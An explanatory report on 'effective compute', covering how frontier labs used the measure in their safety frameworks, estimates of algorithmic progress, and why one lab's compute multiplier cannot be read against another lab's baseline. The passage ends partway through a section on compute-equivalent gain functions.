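# Comparing effective compute between rival AI labs

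## What effective compute measures and why labs are compared on it

Effective compute measures how good an AI model is by the amount of computation that an older, fixed method of building models would have needed to produce an equally good one. AI companies wrote it into their safety policies from 2023 on, mainly to decide when a new model had improved enough to need another round of safety tests. For that purpose, a company compares a new model with its own past models. Effective compute is also one candidate unit for comparing the models of rival companies, which is harder.

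### Compute, recipes and multipliers

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well, which takes a vast number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The total number of operations used to train a model is its *training compute*. In this report, 1e26 FLOP means a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

A model's quality depends on both compute and the training *recipe*. The recipe consists of the architecture (how the network is laid out), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers), the data and the many settings of the run. Two teams can use the same amount of compute and produce models of quite different quality.

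If a team keeps the recipe fixed and adds compute, performance improves, usually along a fairly regular path. So the team can train a series of small models, each on several times more compute than the last, measure each one's performance, and fit a curve to the results. The team can use this curve, called the recipe's *scaling curve*, to estimate what a much larger run would achieve before paying for it.

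A better recipe has its own curve, which reaches a given performance with less compute. To measure the improvement, the team picks a reference recipe, the *baseline*, and works out how many times more compute the baseline would need to match the new one. This is the *compute-equivalent gain*, and a *multiplier* is that gain stated as one number at one scale. *Effective compute* is training compute times the multiplier.

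Suppose a lab trains a new model on 3e25 FLOP and tests it. From the scaling curve of its old recipe, the lab finds that the old recipe would need 1e26 FLOP to reach the same score. The new model's effective compute is therefore 1e26 FLOP, which is the 3e25 FLOP used in training times a multiplier of about 3.3.

That is circular in this direction, because effective compute is read off the old curve and the multiplier is then calculated from it. In practice, a lab may instead measure a multiplier in small experiments and apply it to the large run. The lab may never have trained the old recipe anywhere near 1e26 FLOP, in which case the figure depends on extrapolating a curve beyond its last data point.

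Whether the shortcut works depends on the shape of the two curves. Suppose the old recipe's error falls with compute C as A × C^(−a), and the new recipe's as B × C^(−b). Setting the two errors equal gives

multiplier = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the curves are equally steep (a = b), C drops out and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new recipe's exponent is 10% larger, the multiplier grows as C^0.1, so it doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute. A change like this is a *scale-dependent improvement*, and its multiplier means little unless the scale is stated.

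Training recipes tend to improve, so the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time. Researchers call this fall *algorithmic progress*, and some summarize it as a yearly rate.

### How the measure entered company policy

The companies that build the most capable models (the *frontier*) publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they would add if a model had them. Thorough testing is slow (Anthropic at one point allowed itself about a month for a full round), so a company needs a rule for when a model has changed enough to test again.

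Raw compute makes a poor rule because it doesn't reflect changes in the recipe. Suppose the lab in the example last tested a model it had trained with the old recipe, using 2e25 FLOP. The new model used only 1.5 times as much raw compute, but its effective compute was 1e26 FLOP, five times that of the old model.

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) committed to running evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after every increase of more than 2x in effective compute and any "major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI also used a multiplier as a sign of danger. It placed models that can do AI research fully on their own in the highest risk category, and gave the example of a model that finds and validates a 2x improvement in compute efficiency without help.

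Five months later, in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* of May 2024, Google DeepMind chose a wider interval, aiming to evaluate its models each time their effective compute grew 6x. The tests were also meant to give warning while a model was still a 6x increase in effective compute away from a dangerous capability level. Google described effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. It said a 6x increase corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. That fits the common practice of growing model and dataset in equal proportion, which would make each about 2.45 (the square root of 6) times larger.

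Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. One way to qualify was to improve on automated tests in risky domains by the equivalent of 4x or more in effective compute.

The fivefold step in the example would therefore have set off new tests under OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's, and not under Google's. (This assumes that all three would have computed the same fivefold step, which nothing in the policies guarantees.)

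Anthropic gives the most careful of the definitions, in a footnote. It defines effective compute as a metric based on scaling trends that accounts for both FLOP and algorithmic improvements. An increase of K means that a pretrained model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as it would have if the baseline model had been trained with K times as much compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining, the main training run on text, using a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, relevant to the dangers it was watching for. It called how to do this "an open research question" and said it would explore different methods. Because the concept was fairly new, it said it might replace it with a similar one.

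The value of K in that footnote depends on which tasks are included and how they are weighted, so two honest teams could report different values for the same pair of models. The definition also covers only pretrained models. It leaves out *post-training*, the further training that comes after the main run, which includes reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, so six months of accumulated improvements from them also triggered a full assessment. Google used a three-month interval in the same way.

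Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic also used effective compute to help decide when to pause training. If a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would not train another of "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more of the first model's effective compute.

In all of these clauses the company compares a model with its own earlier models, so none of the three companies needed to know anything about a competitor to apply its rule. The people measuring know both training recipes and can rerun the old one if in doubt. An error in the multiplier makes a round of tests come somewhat early or late.

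### What became of the clauses

The numerical triggers have since gone from all three frameworks.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, has no 4x rule. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. It sets no numerical threshold for either judgment.

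The arithmetic of effective compute still appears in one place, a footnote to Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress in overall capabilities, and the footnote gives an example of such a doubling. If a normal year brings 3x more compute and a 3x gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a 9x "effective scaleup", a year at double the rate would bring something like 81x, the product of two normal years' gains (9 times 9). The example does not commit Anthropic to measuring progress that way, and the company concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

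Google DeepMind dropped the term "effective compute". Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026), the company runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it makes a "material capability change assessment" after each post-training run, based on the model's provenance, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks. It replaces the 6x buffer with "alert thresholds" set a little below each dangerous capability level, and it may test more often if progress speeds up.

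OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) makes deployment the trigger for testing. The company tests every frontier model it plans to release, any agentic system that substantially extends the capability frontier (including agents for internal use only), and smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly strong. OpenAI now measures the speed of AI self-improvement in model generations and calendar time. The most serious level includes achieving an improvement like that from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

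The companies' own remarks suggest two reasons why the measure faded. First, it was hard to use even in-house. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the 6x safety buffer that its first policy called for. Its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on empirical observation and rough predictions. Second, post-training has grown. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before, and a metric defined on pretrained models would miss much of that.

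### Commitments that depend on who is ahead

A lab can schedule its own tests without effective compute, as the current frameworks show. But some promises depend on a lab's position relative to others, so keeping them requires comparing labs. For example, a lab might promise not to advance the frontier, meaning it would release nothing better than the best model that already exists. To keep that promise, it would have to place its own unreleased model and its rivals' models on one scale, and so would anyone checking its compliance. A promise to slow down while ahead would require the same comparison.

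Anthropic's current policy contains a commitment that depends on having a lead, though no outright promise to stay behind the frontier. The commitment is in an appendix on competitors, which was already in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), under the heading "Anthropic in the lead". It applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed to meet that requirement, until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

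The commitment is conditional because Anthropic gave up an unconditional one. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the earlier policy as tying capability levels to required safeguards and including a commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under that reasoning, a company's obligations to the public depend on where its competitors are.

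Anthropic mostly doesn't say how it will judge the lead. It names no metric, and it doesn't define how large a "significant" lead is or how many months count as "soon". It warns that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer decides how to interpret the policy.

The definition of "highly capable" makes the comparison even harder. A model qualifies if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, either by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or through the doubled rate of progress described above. Anthropic can look for signs of either internally, but to say that no rival will soon cross the threshold, it would have to estimate the rival's rate of progress from outside.

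*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expects from future models. The company did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. If a highly capable model is now imminent, the lead commitment depends on the evidence about competitors.

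Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic gave the pace of development as its reason, and its policy allows it to pause whether or not it is ahead, so the pause should not be read as an application of the lead commitment.

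OpenAI and Google also have clauses about competitors, though these concern safeguards rather than a lead. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with the same dangerous level of capability and without comparable protections. Google may consider whether a competitor's public model has reached the same capability level with weaker protections. Both companies can, at least in principle, test a released model directly. Anthropic's commitment concerns models that do not exist yet, and public benchmark scores are a weak guide to those.

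Forecasting what a rival lab will soon build requires estimating how much compute the rival has and how much performance it gets from each unit. Effective compute is appealing because it combines the two. However, each lab measures it relative to its own older training recipe, so an effective compute of 1e26 at one lab may not equal 1e26 at another.

Recent attempts to measure progress from outside are still far from adequate. AP (2026) reported on November 5 that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which again compares a lab with its own past. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two documents on Anthropic, which had given it extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's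 July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot weigh most of that evidence themselves because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A lab's multiplier and the recipe changes behind it seem to be that kind of information.

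## The case for one industry-wide rate of algorithmic progress

The simplest way to put two labs' models into the same units is to assume that recipes improve at the same pace everywhere. An analyst then needs just one number, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and applies it to each model by release date. If the rate is g, and a lab spends C operations training a model that it releases t years after some reference date, then

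effective compute = C × g^t

With a single industry-wide rate of algorithmic progress of 3x a year, a model that took 2e25 FLOP to train and came out two years after the reference date has an effective compute of 1.8e26 FLOP, whichever lab built it. One reason to use a single rate is that new techniques seem to spread quickly between labs. Another is that several ways of measuring the rate give gains of a few-fold a year.

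In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI compared adjusting compute for algorithmic progress to adjusting money for inflation. A dollar bought less in 2019 than in 2012, while a computing operation accomplished more, so comparisons across years need a correction in both cases. A single rate of progress applies to every lab, just as a price index applies to every buyer.

Researchers mostly use a single rate to study the industry as a whole. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in hardware, investment and algorithmic efficiency into one growth rate for effective compute, about 10x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the algorithmic part at 2x to 6x a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites 3x to 60x, because a legal limit on training compute would have to be lowered as training methods improve. Tadepalli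 (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed a rate to model whether AI research could become self-accelerating, and found that published estimates differed by an order of magnitude. Uncertainty about this rate affected the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

For questions like these, it does little harm if some labs are ahead of the average and others behind. Comparing labs is more demanding. Under a single rate, the ratio of lab A's effective compute to lab B's is

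(C_A / C_B) × g^(t_A − t_B)

If both models came out on the same day, g cancels out, leaving only the ratio of raw training compute. If A's model came out six months later, A gets an extra factor of 1.7 when g is 3x a year, 3.2 when it is 10x and 7.1 when it is 50x. Most of the research has gone into estimating g, but an analyst comparing two models released on the same day can get the right answer even with a badly wrong estimate of it, provided the two recipes are equally good.

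### Rerunning old models

Hernandez and Brown started with AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012. They measured how much compute it took to train later networks to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, using mainly open-source versions of those networks. AlexNet took about 2.7e17 FLOP to train. GoogLeNet matched its accuracy with 4.3 times less compute in 2014, ShuffleNet with 21 times less in 2017, and EfficientNet with 44 times less in May 2019. A 44-fold reduction over seven years is about 1.7x a year.

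Progress elsewhere was faster, at least over shorter periods. In translation, the Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) beat a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 3.9x a year. AlphaZero matched its year-old predecessor's strength at Go with 8 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown stressed that they had only a few data points on a few tasks, and said it was unclear how far the trends would generalize.

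Their method used public recipes, so a researcher could train the networks and count the operations without guessing what any company had done. Most later methods lack this advantage. Leading labs now keep their recipes secret, and often their training compute too, so later estimates depend more on statistics.

### A scaling law that improves with time

A statistical estimate fits a formula to models that various people have already trained, splitting their improvement into a part due to size and a part due to the passing of time. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this for about a hundred image-recognition models in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper from Epoch AI (a research group that tracks trends in AI). They found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), or 2.5x a year.

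The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They started from an existing scaling law for a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and added a term for time to each part:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−r·t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−s·t)

Here N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), D is the amount of training text and t is the number of years since a reference date. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The constants A, B, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow, while r and s describe how it falls with time at a fixed size.

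The time terms make a model behave as if it were larger than it is. After t years, N parameters do the work of N × e^(r·t/α), and the training text stretches in the same way, by e^(s·t/β). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows by the product of the two factors, and it doubles every

ln 2 / (r/α + s/β) years

The exponents α and β are in the denominators, so the estimated rate of progress depends on the fitted benefit of size. A fit that underestimates this benefit will overestimate the rate of progress.

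Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers, plus 25 that they evaluated themselves, scored on standard text collections (two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank). About 231 had the information the formula needs. Keeping at most three models from any one paper removed about 50 more. They compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In the version they chose, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. They round this to eight months, or about 2.8x a year, which others often round to 3x.

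The estimate is more uncertain than the headline figure suggests, and the uncertainty grew between versions of the paper. The first version has a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year. The version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference has the same central estimate, but its 90% interval is 2 to 22 months, or 1.5x to 64x a year. The range of 2x to 6x in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* looks like the earlier, narrower interval.

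Ho and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Models grew at the same time as algorithms improved, so the two effects are hard to separate in the data. Extending their trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000x, but nothing in the dataset directly shows a gain that large. The formula also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

Using one industry-wide rate also assumes that the rate is constant over time. Ho and colleagues tested for changes of pace and found a marked difference only between the periods before and after 2017, but they had too little data to rule out smaller changes. There may have been a large change since their study. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's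 own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year through 2025 and by about 0.156 a year from early 2026, seven times as fast. More training compute also lowers loss, so this does not mean that algorithmic progress became seven times as fast. Still, a rate fitted to models from 2012 to 2023 may be a poor guide to models released in 2026.

### Lines on a graph

A more direct method doesn't use the formula. The analyst picks a level of capability, finds the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draws a line through those points. The slope of the line is the rate. Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 paper, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach in a 2026 review of the field for Epoch AI.

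Aaron Scher used this method in 2025 and got a median of 16x a year across capability levels. His overall best guess was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. These estimates are much higher than 2.8x, partly because the method measures how fast models trained with less compute catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. A lab that is catching up can learn from the models ahead of it, for example by training on their outputs (distillation). A lab at the frontier has no better model to copy, so its own training recipe may improve more slowly.

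With so few models at each level, the lines can also give extreme rates. One of Scher's capability levels gives about 30,000x a year. In a more extreme example from Ho, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain in one month would be 5^12 a year, or about 240 million. The gap is better explained by a difference in quality between the two companies' recipes. The method can't account for such differences, so it counts them as progress over time.

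Comparing two models from one company avoids this. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho's review uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate a gain of 2x to 5x a year. That compounds to about 30x to 3,000x over five years, so even this fairly clean comparison gives a very uncertain estimate.

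### Choosing one number

People inside the labs have better data but rarely publish it. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year", in a passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", many of them small (about 1.2x), some around 2x and a few around 10x. He cited an older figure of 1.68x a year from a 2020 paper by his team, presumably the AlexNet result, and thought progress had sped up a lot since then.

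There are also rumors of 10x yearly gains inside companies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that a company gets such a figure by using the scaling curve of last year's recipe to estimate how much compute that recipe would need to match its newest model. If so, each rumored figure compares a lab's newest model with that same lab's earlier recipe.

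*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a newer estimate. Patel and Han chose a representative open recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of these, using up to 1e19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Compute efficiency improved 12x from better data and 3.7x from better models. The two gains were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year. This estimate excludes any improvements the labs kept private.

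Ho's review puts the rate at around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he cautions that these numbers are subjective and might change from day to day. His figure covers all training, including post-training, which is one reason it exceeds most of the estimates in the table below. The table converts halving times to yearly gains and includes a 2025 estimate by Parker Whitfill and two colleagues that Ho lists.

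| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.5x–64x (90%) |
| Whitfill and two colleagues | Language models, mostly pretraining | 3x | 2x–40x (95%) |
| Scher | Catch-up, mostly pretraining | 16x (median) | 2x–200x (80%, around a best guess of 20x) |
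| gpt-oss-20b against GPT-3 | Two OpenAI models | 2x–5x | none |
| Amodei | Frontier labs, early 2025 | 4x | none |
| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.9x | none |
| Ho's review | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

Ho thinks the main reason for the spread is a shortage of good data. A statistical estimate needs each model's training compute, its release date and a measure of its capability. Companies often don't disclose the compute, and few benchmarks cover a long period because they become too easy within a few years. The estimate also depends on which family of models is used to relate compute to capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), different choices give estimates from 1x to 50x a year.

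Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Most of the estimates don't fully cover post-training, because there is little public information on the compute it uses. Labs may also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is in everyday use (Ho thinks this effect is modest).

Ho also has doubts about his own best guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year DeepSeek-V3's recipe should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two don't look that different as algorithms. He suggests that better data, and techniques whose benefit grows with scale, could explain the discrepancy.

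### Training efficiency and falling prices

Some of the apparent agreement between methods comes from mixing up different quantities. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, compares three similar figures. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of eight months, and Amodei's 4x a year is equivalent to six months. A third group estimated that efficiency in *running* open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, improves about 3x a year, a halving time of seven and a half months. Byrnes argues that all three figures measure different things. The first two concern training, while the third concerns the cost of using a finished model. He attributes the improvement in the third mainly to companies distilling their best models into ever better small ones.

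Prices can fall much faster than training efficiency improves. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped 13x a year. The drop is about 75x a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7x a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Chips also get cheaper over that time. We can therefore infer little from falling prices about how much compute it takes to train a model.

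Even training costs can be a misleading measure of algorithmic progress. Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, about 600x less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. He suggests that, roughly, cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better learning algorithms 5x, getting more work out of the same chips 2.5x, and better data 8x. Only the better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed. Together they account for a 40x reduction, or 1.7x a year, while the dollar cost fell about 2.5x a year.

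The distinction matters when an analyst multiplies the rate by training compute. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and new bottlenecks between them cut the usable share of their capacity from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. Byrnes suspects that Amodei would call this a 1.5x compute multiplier. But the lab's count of operations already includes the recovered capacity, so applying the multiplier as well would count the gain twice. That could make 4x a year too high a rate for converting FLOP into effective compute, though Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei included in it.

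### What happens if labs differ

The most serious objection to these estimates is that a single rate requires assuming all labs have equally good algorithms at any given time. Ho and colleagues' formula implies this because its time terms depend only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than university researchers.

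Labs decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their recipes work in small experiments, so recipe quality and run size are probably related. If they are, the formula attributes some of the recipe's effect, good or bad, to the size of the run, whereas random differences between labs would only add noise.

A made-up example with two labs shows the effect. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and every lab's recipe becomes ten times more efficient every two years, or about 3.2 times a year. Lab B always uses ten times as much compute as lab A, but its recipe is always 3.2 times less efficient than lab A's.

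| | Training compute | Recipe efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, start | 1e24 FLOP | 1 | 50 |
| Lab B, start | 1e25 FLOP | 0.32 | 55 |
| Lab A, two years later | 1e25 FLOP | 10 | 70 |
| Lab B, two years later | 1e26 FLOP | 3.2 | 75 |

An analyst sees each lab's compute and scores, and assumes that the two labs' recipes are equally good at each date. At the start, lab B has ten times lab A's compute and scores 5 points more, so the analyst concludes that ten times the compute is worth 5 points. Over the next two years, each lab increases its compute tenfold and gains 20 points. The analyst attributes 5 of those points to compute and 15 to better recipes. At 5 points per tenfold increase, 15 points equal a thousandfold gain over the two years, or 32x a year, whereas the true rate is 3.2x a year.

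The analyst's formula fits all four scores exactly, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. If the lab with more compute had the better recipe by the same margin, the error would go the other way. The formula would attribute 15 points to a tenfold increase in compute and only 5 of the 20 points gained to better recipes, and its estimate of algorithmic progress would be about 1.5x a year.

Whitfill proves the general result under mild conditions and finds it plausible that published rates are either too low or too high. The companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, which would make the rates too low. Or a lab with better algorithms may need less data to beat its rivals, which would make them too high.

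To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated data using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These results depend heavily on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

The figure of nine comes from comparing separate estimates of β, the exponent for data in the formula. Two groups had measured it by training models with the algorithms held fixed, and got about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Dividing by an exponent that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. This factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not the yearly multiple, so correcting for it would turn an eight-month halving time into six years, and 2.8x a year into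 about 1.12x.

That would mean almost no progress, but Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. In a shorter summary, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill describes the ninefold figure as speculative and the evidence as weak.

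In his review, Ho accepts the objection, calling the assumption of equal software "clearly false" and the argument potentially devastating for his own paper. He still thinks progress of "several times per year" is likely, because different approaches support it, and the early results in image recognition, Amodei's guess, and the comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 are all consistent with it.

The first of those reasons is fairly weak. Whitfill's problem affects almost any estimate that relies on models other people chose to train, and those are the estimates that Ho's review compares. If they share a bias, they can agree and all be wrong. Comparisons that don't depend on how different labs chose their compute are better evidence. Hernandez and Brown measured public recipes and got 1.7x a year for images. Patel and Han's experiments imply 1.9x for small language models, the two OpenAI models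 give 2x to 5x, and Amodei, who could see one lab's internal results, guessed 4x. All of these are well above 1.12x. They are also well below 10x, though the experiments leave out post-training and the labs' private improvements. So "several times per year" seems to hold up despite Whitfill's objection, but the objection still applies to the higher estimates.

### How quickly techniques spread

Even a sound estimate of g is not enough to compare two labs if their recipes differ. In the example, an analyst who assumes equal recipes concludes that lab B's model has ten times the effective compute of lab A's, when the true ratio is 3.2. The error comes from that assumption, and correcting the rate from 32x to 3.2x does not reduce it, because both models have the same date and g cancels.

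The remaining argument is that techniques spread too fast for large gaps to last. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, and with less training compute. Ho finds this less mysterious if software improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation. But the more DeepSeek relied on distillation, the less its result shows that its recipe was as good as OpenAI's, though it still shows how quickly a follower can copy a capability. The open recipes that Patel and Han used are better evidence that techniques spread, because each combined that year's publicly known improvements, which any lab could adopt.

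When progress is fast, labs can differ in efficiency even if techniques spread quickly. A lab that adopts its rivals' improvements six months late has a recipe 1.7 times less efficient than theirs if efficiency grows 3x a year, and 3.2 times less efficient if it grows 10x a year. So if the higher estimates of g are right, techniques must spread very fast for the labs' recipes to be close to equally efficient.

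Sometimes the delay may be longer than six months. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests, as one possible explanation, that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, but Anthropic got it about a year later. The scores also depend on how much compute each company had, so differences in compute could explain part of the delay.

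## The case that a multiplier holds only for its own baseline

Each lab measures its multiplier against its own earlier recipe, and there is a good case that the number has no meaning apart from that baseline. If so, an analyst couldn't apply one lab's multiplier to another lab's models, or compare two labs' multipliers to see who is ahead. This would limit the use of asking each lab for its own multiplier instead of applying an industry-wide rate when recipes differ, even though a lab knows its recipe far better than any outsider does.

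### Two labs with different starting points

Suppose lab B's old recipe needs 4x as much compute as lab A's old recipe to reach the same score. Both labs then improve their recipes, and each trains a new model on 1e26 FLOP. Lab A reports that its new recipe is 2x as efficient as its old one, and lab B reports that its new recipe is 6x as efficient as its old one.

Each lab multiplies its training compute by its own gain, which gives A an effective compute of 2e26 FLOP and B one of 6e26. These figures can't be compared directly, because each is the compute that the lab's own old recipe would have needed. A's old recipe could have done the work behind B's figure with a quarter of the compute, so B has 1.5e26 FLOP in A's units, which is less than A's 2e26.

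| | Training compute | Reported gain | Effective compute in A's units | Effective compute in B's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 1e26 FLOP | 2x | 2e26 | 8e26 |
| Lab B | 1e26 FLOP | 6x | 1.5e26 | 6e26 |

B could report three times A's gain because it started from a much worse recipe. A lab that falls behind and then adopts its rivals' methods may report a very large multiplier, while a lab that was ahead all along has less to gain. Applying one lab's multiplier to the other's model doesn't solve this problem. If an analyst uses A's 2x for both, the two models tie at 2e26.

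Neither lab's report includes the 4, and neither lab can calculate it alone, because doing so requires both labs' old recipes and a shared test.

### Curves that drift apart

The factor of 4 holds at every scale only if the two old recipes have equally steep scaling curves. If it did hold at every scale, one measurement would be enough, as with the conversion between miles and kilometers.

Suppose instead that the exponent of A's old curve is 15% larger than that of B's. Let C be the compute that A's old recipe uses to reach some score. The number of times more compute that B's old recipe needs for that score is then

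conversion factor = 4 × (C / 1e25)^0.15

This is 4 at 1e25 FLOP, about 5.7 at 1e26 and about 8 at 1e27.

B's effective compute was 6e26 in its own units. To convert it to A's units, we find the C at which C times the conversion factor equals 6e26. That C is about 1.05e26, compared with 1.5e26 under a fixed factor of 4, so A's lead is 1.9x instead of 1.3x.

No single constant works across the range. An analyst who measured a factor of 4 at 1e25 FLOP and then applied it to a B figure of 8e27 would get 2e27 in A's units, twice the right answer. A factor of 8 would be correct there, but it would understate the effective compute of B's smaller models by half. A wrong constant can also reverse the ranking of the two labs. If A had reported a gain of only 1.2x, the fixed factor of 4 would put B ahead, 1.5e26 to 1.2e26, when A was actually ahead, 1.2e26 to 1.05e26.

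The size of the lead also depends on whose units the analyst uses. A's lead is 1.9x in A's units and 2.1x in B's, and neither figure is more correct than the other. But any shared baseline ranks the two models in the same order as long as both old curves keep rising, because a better score then corresponds to more compute on either curve.

The same applies to steps of a fixed size. A 4x increase in effective compute at lab B equals about a 3.3x increase in A's units. If both labs had followed Anthropic's old 4x rule, they would have tested after different amounts of improvement.

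### A function in place of a number

A group based mostly at MIT has made this precise. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper they revised in November 2026, replace the single multiplier with a *CEG function*. Take an old recipe, a new recipe and a fixed measure of performance. The CEG function f is the one for which

the old recipe with compute C performs as well as the new recipe with compute C / f(C)

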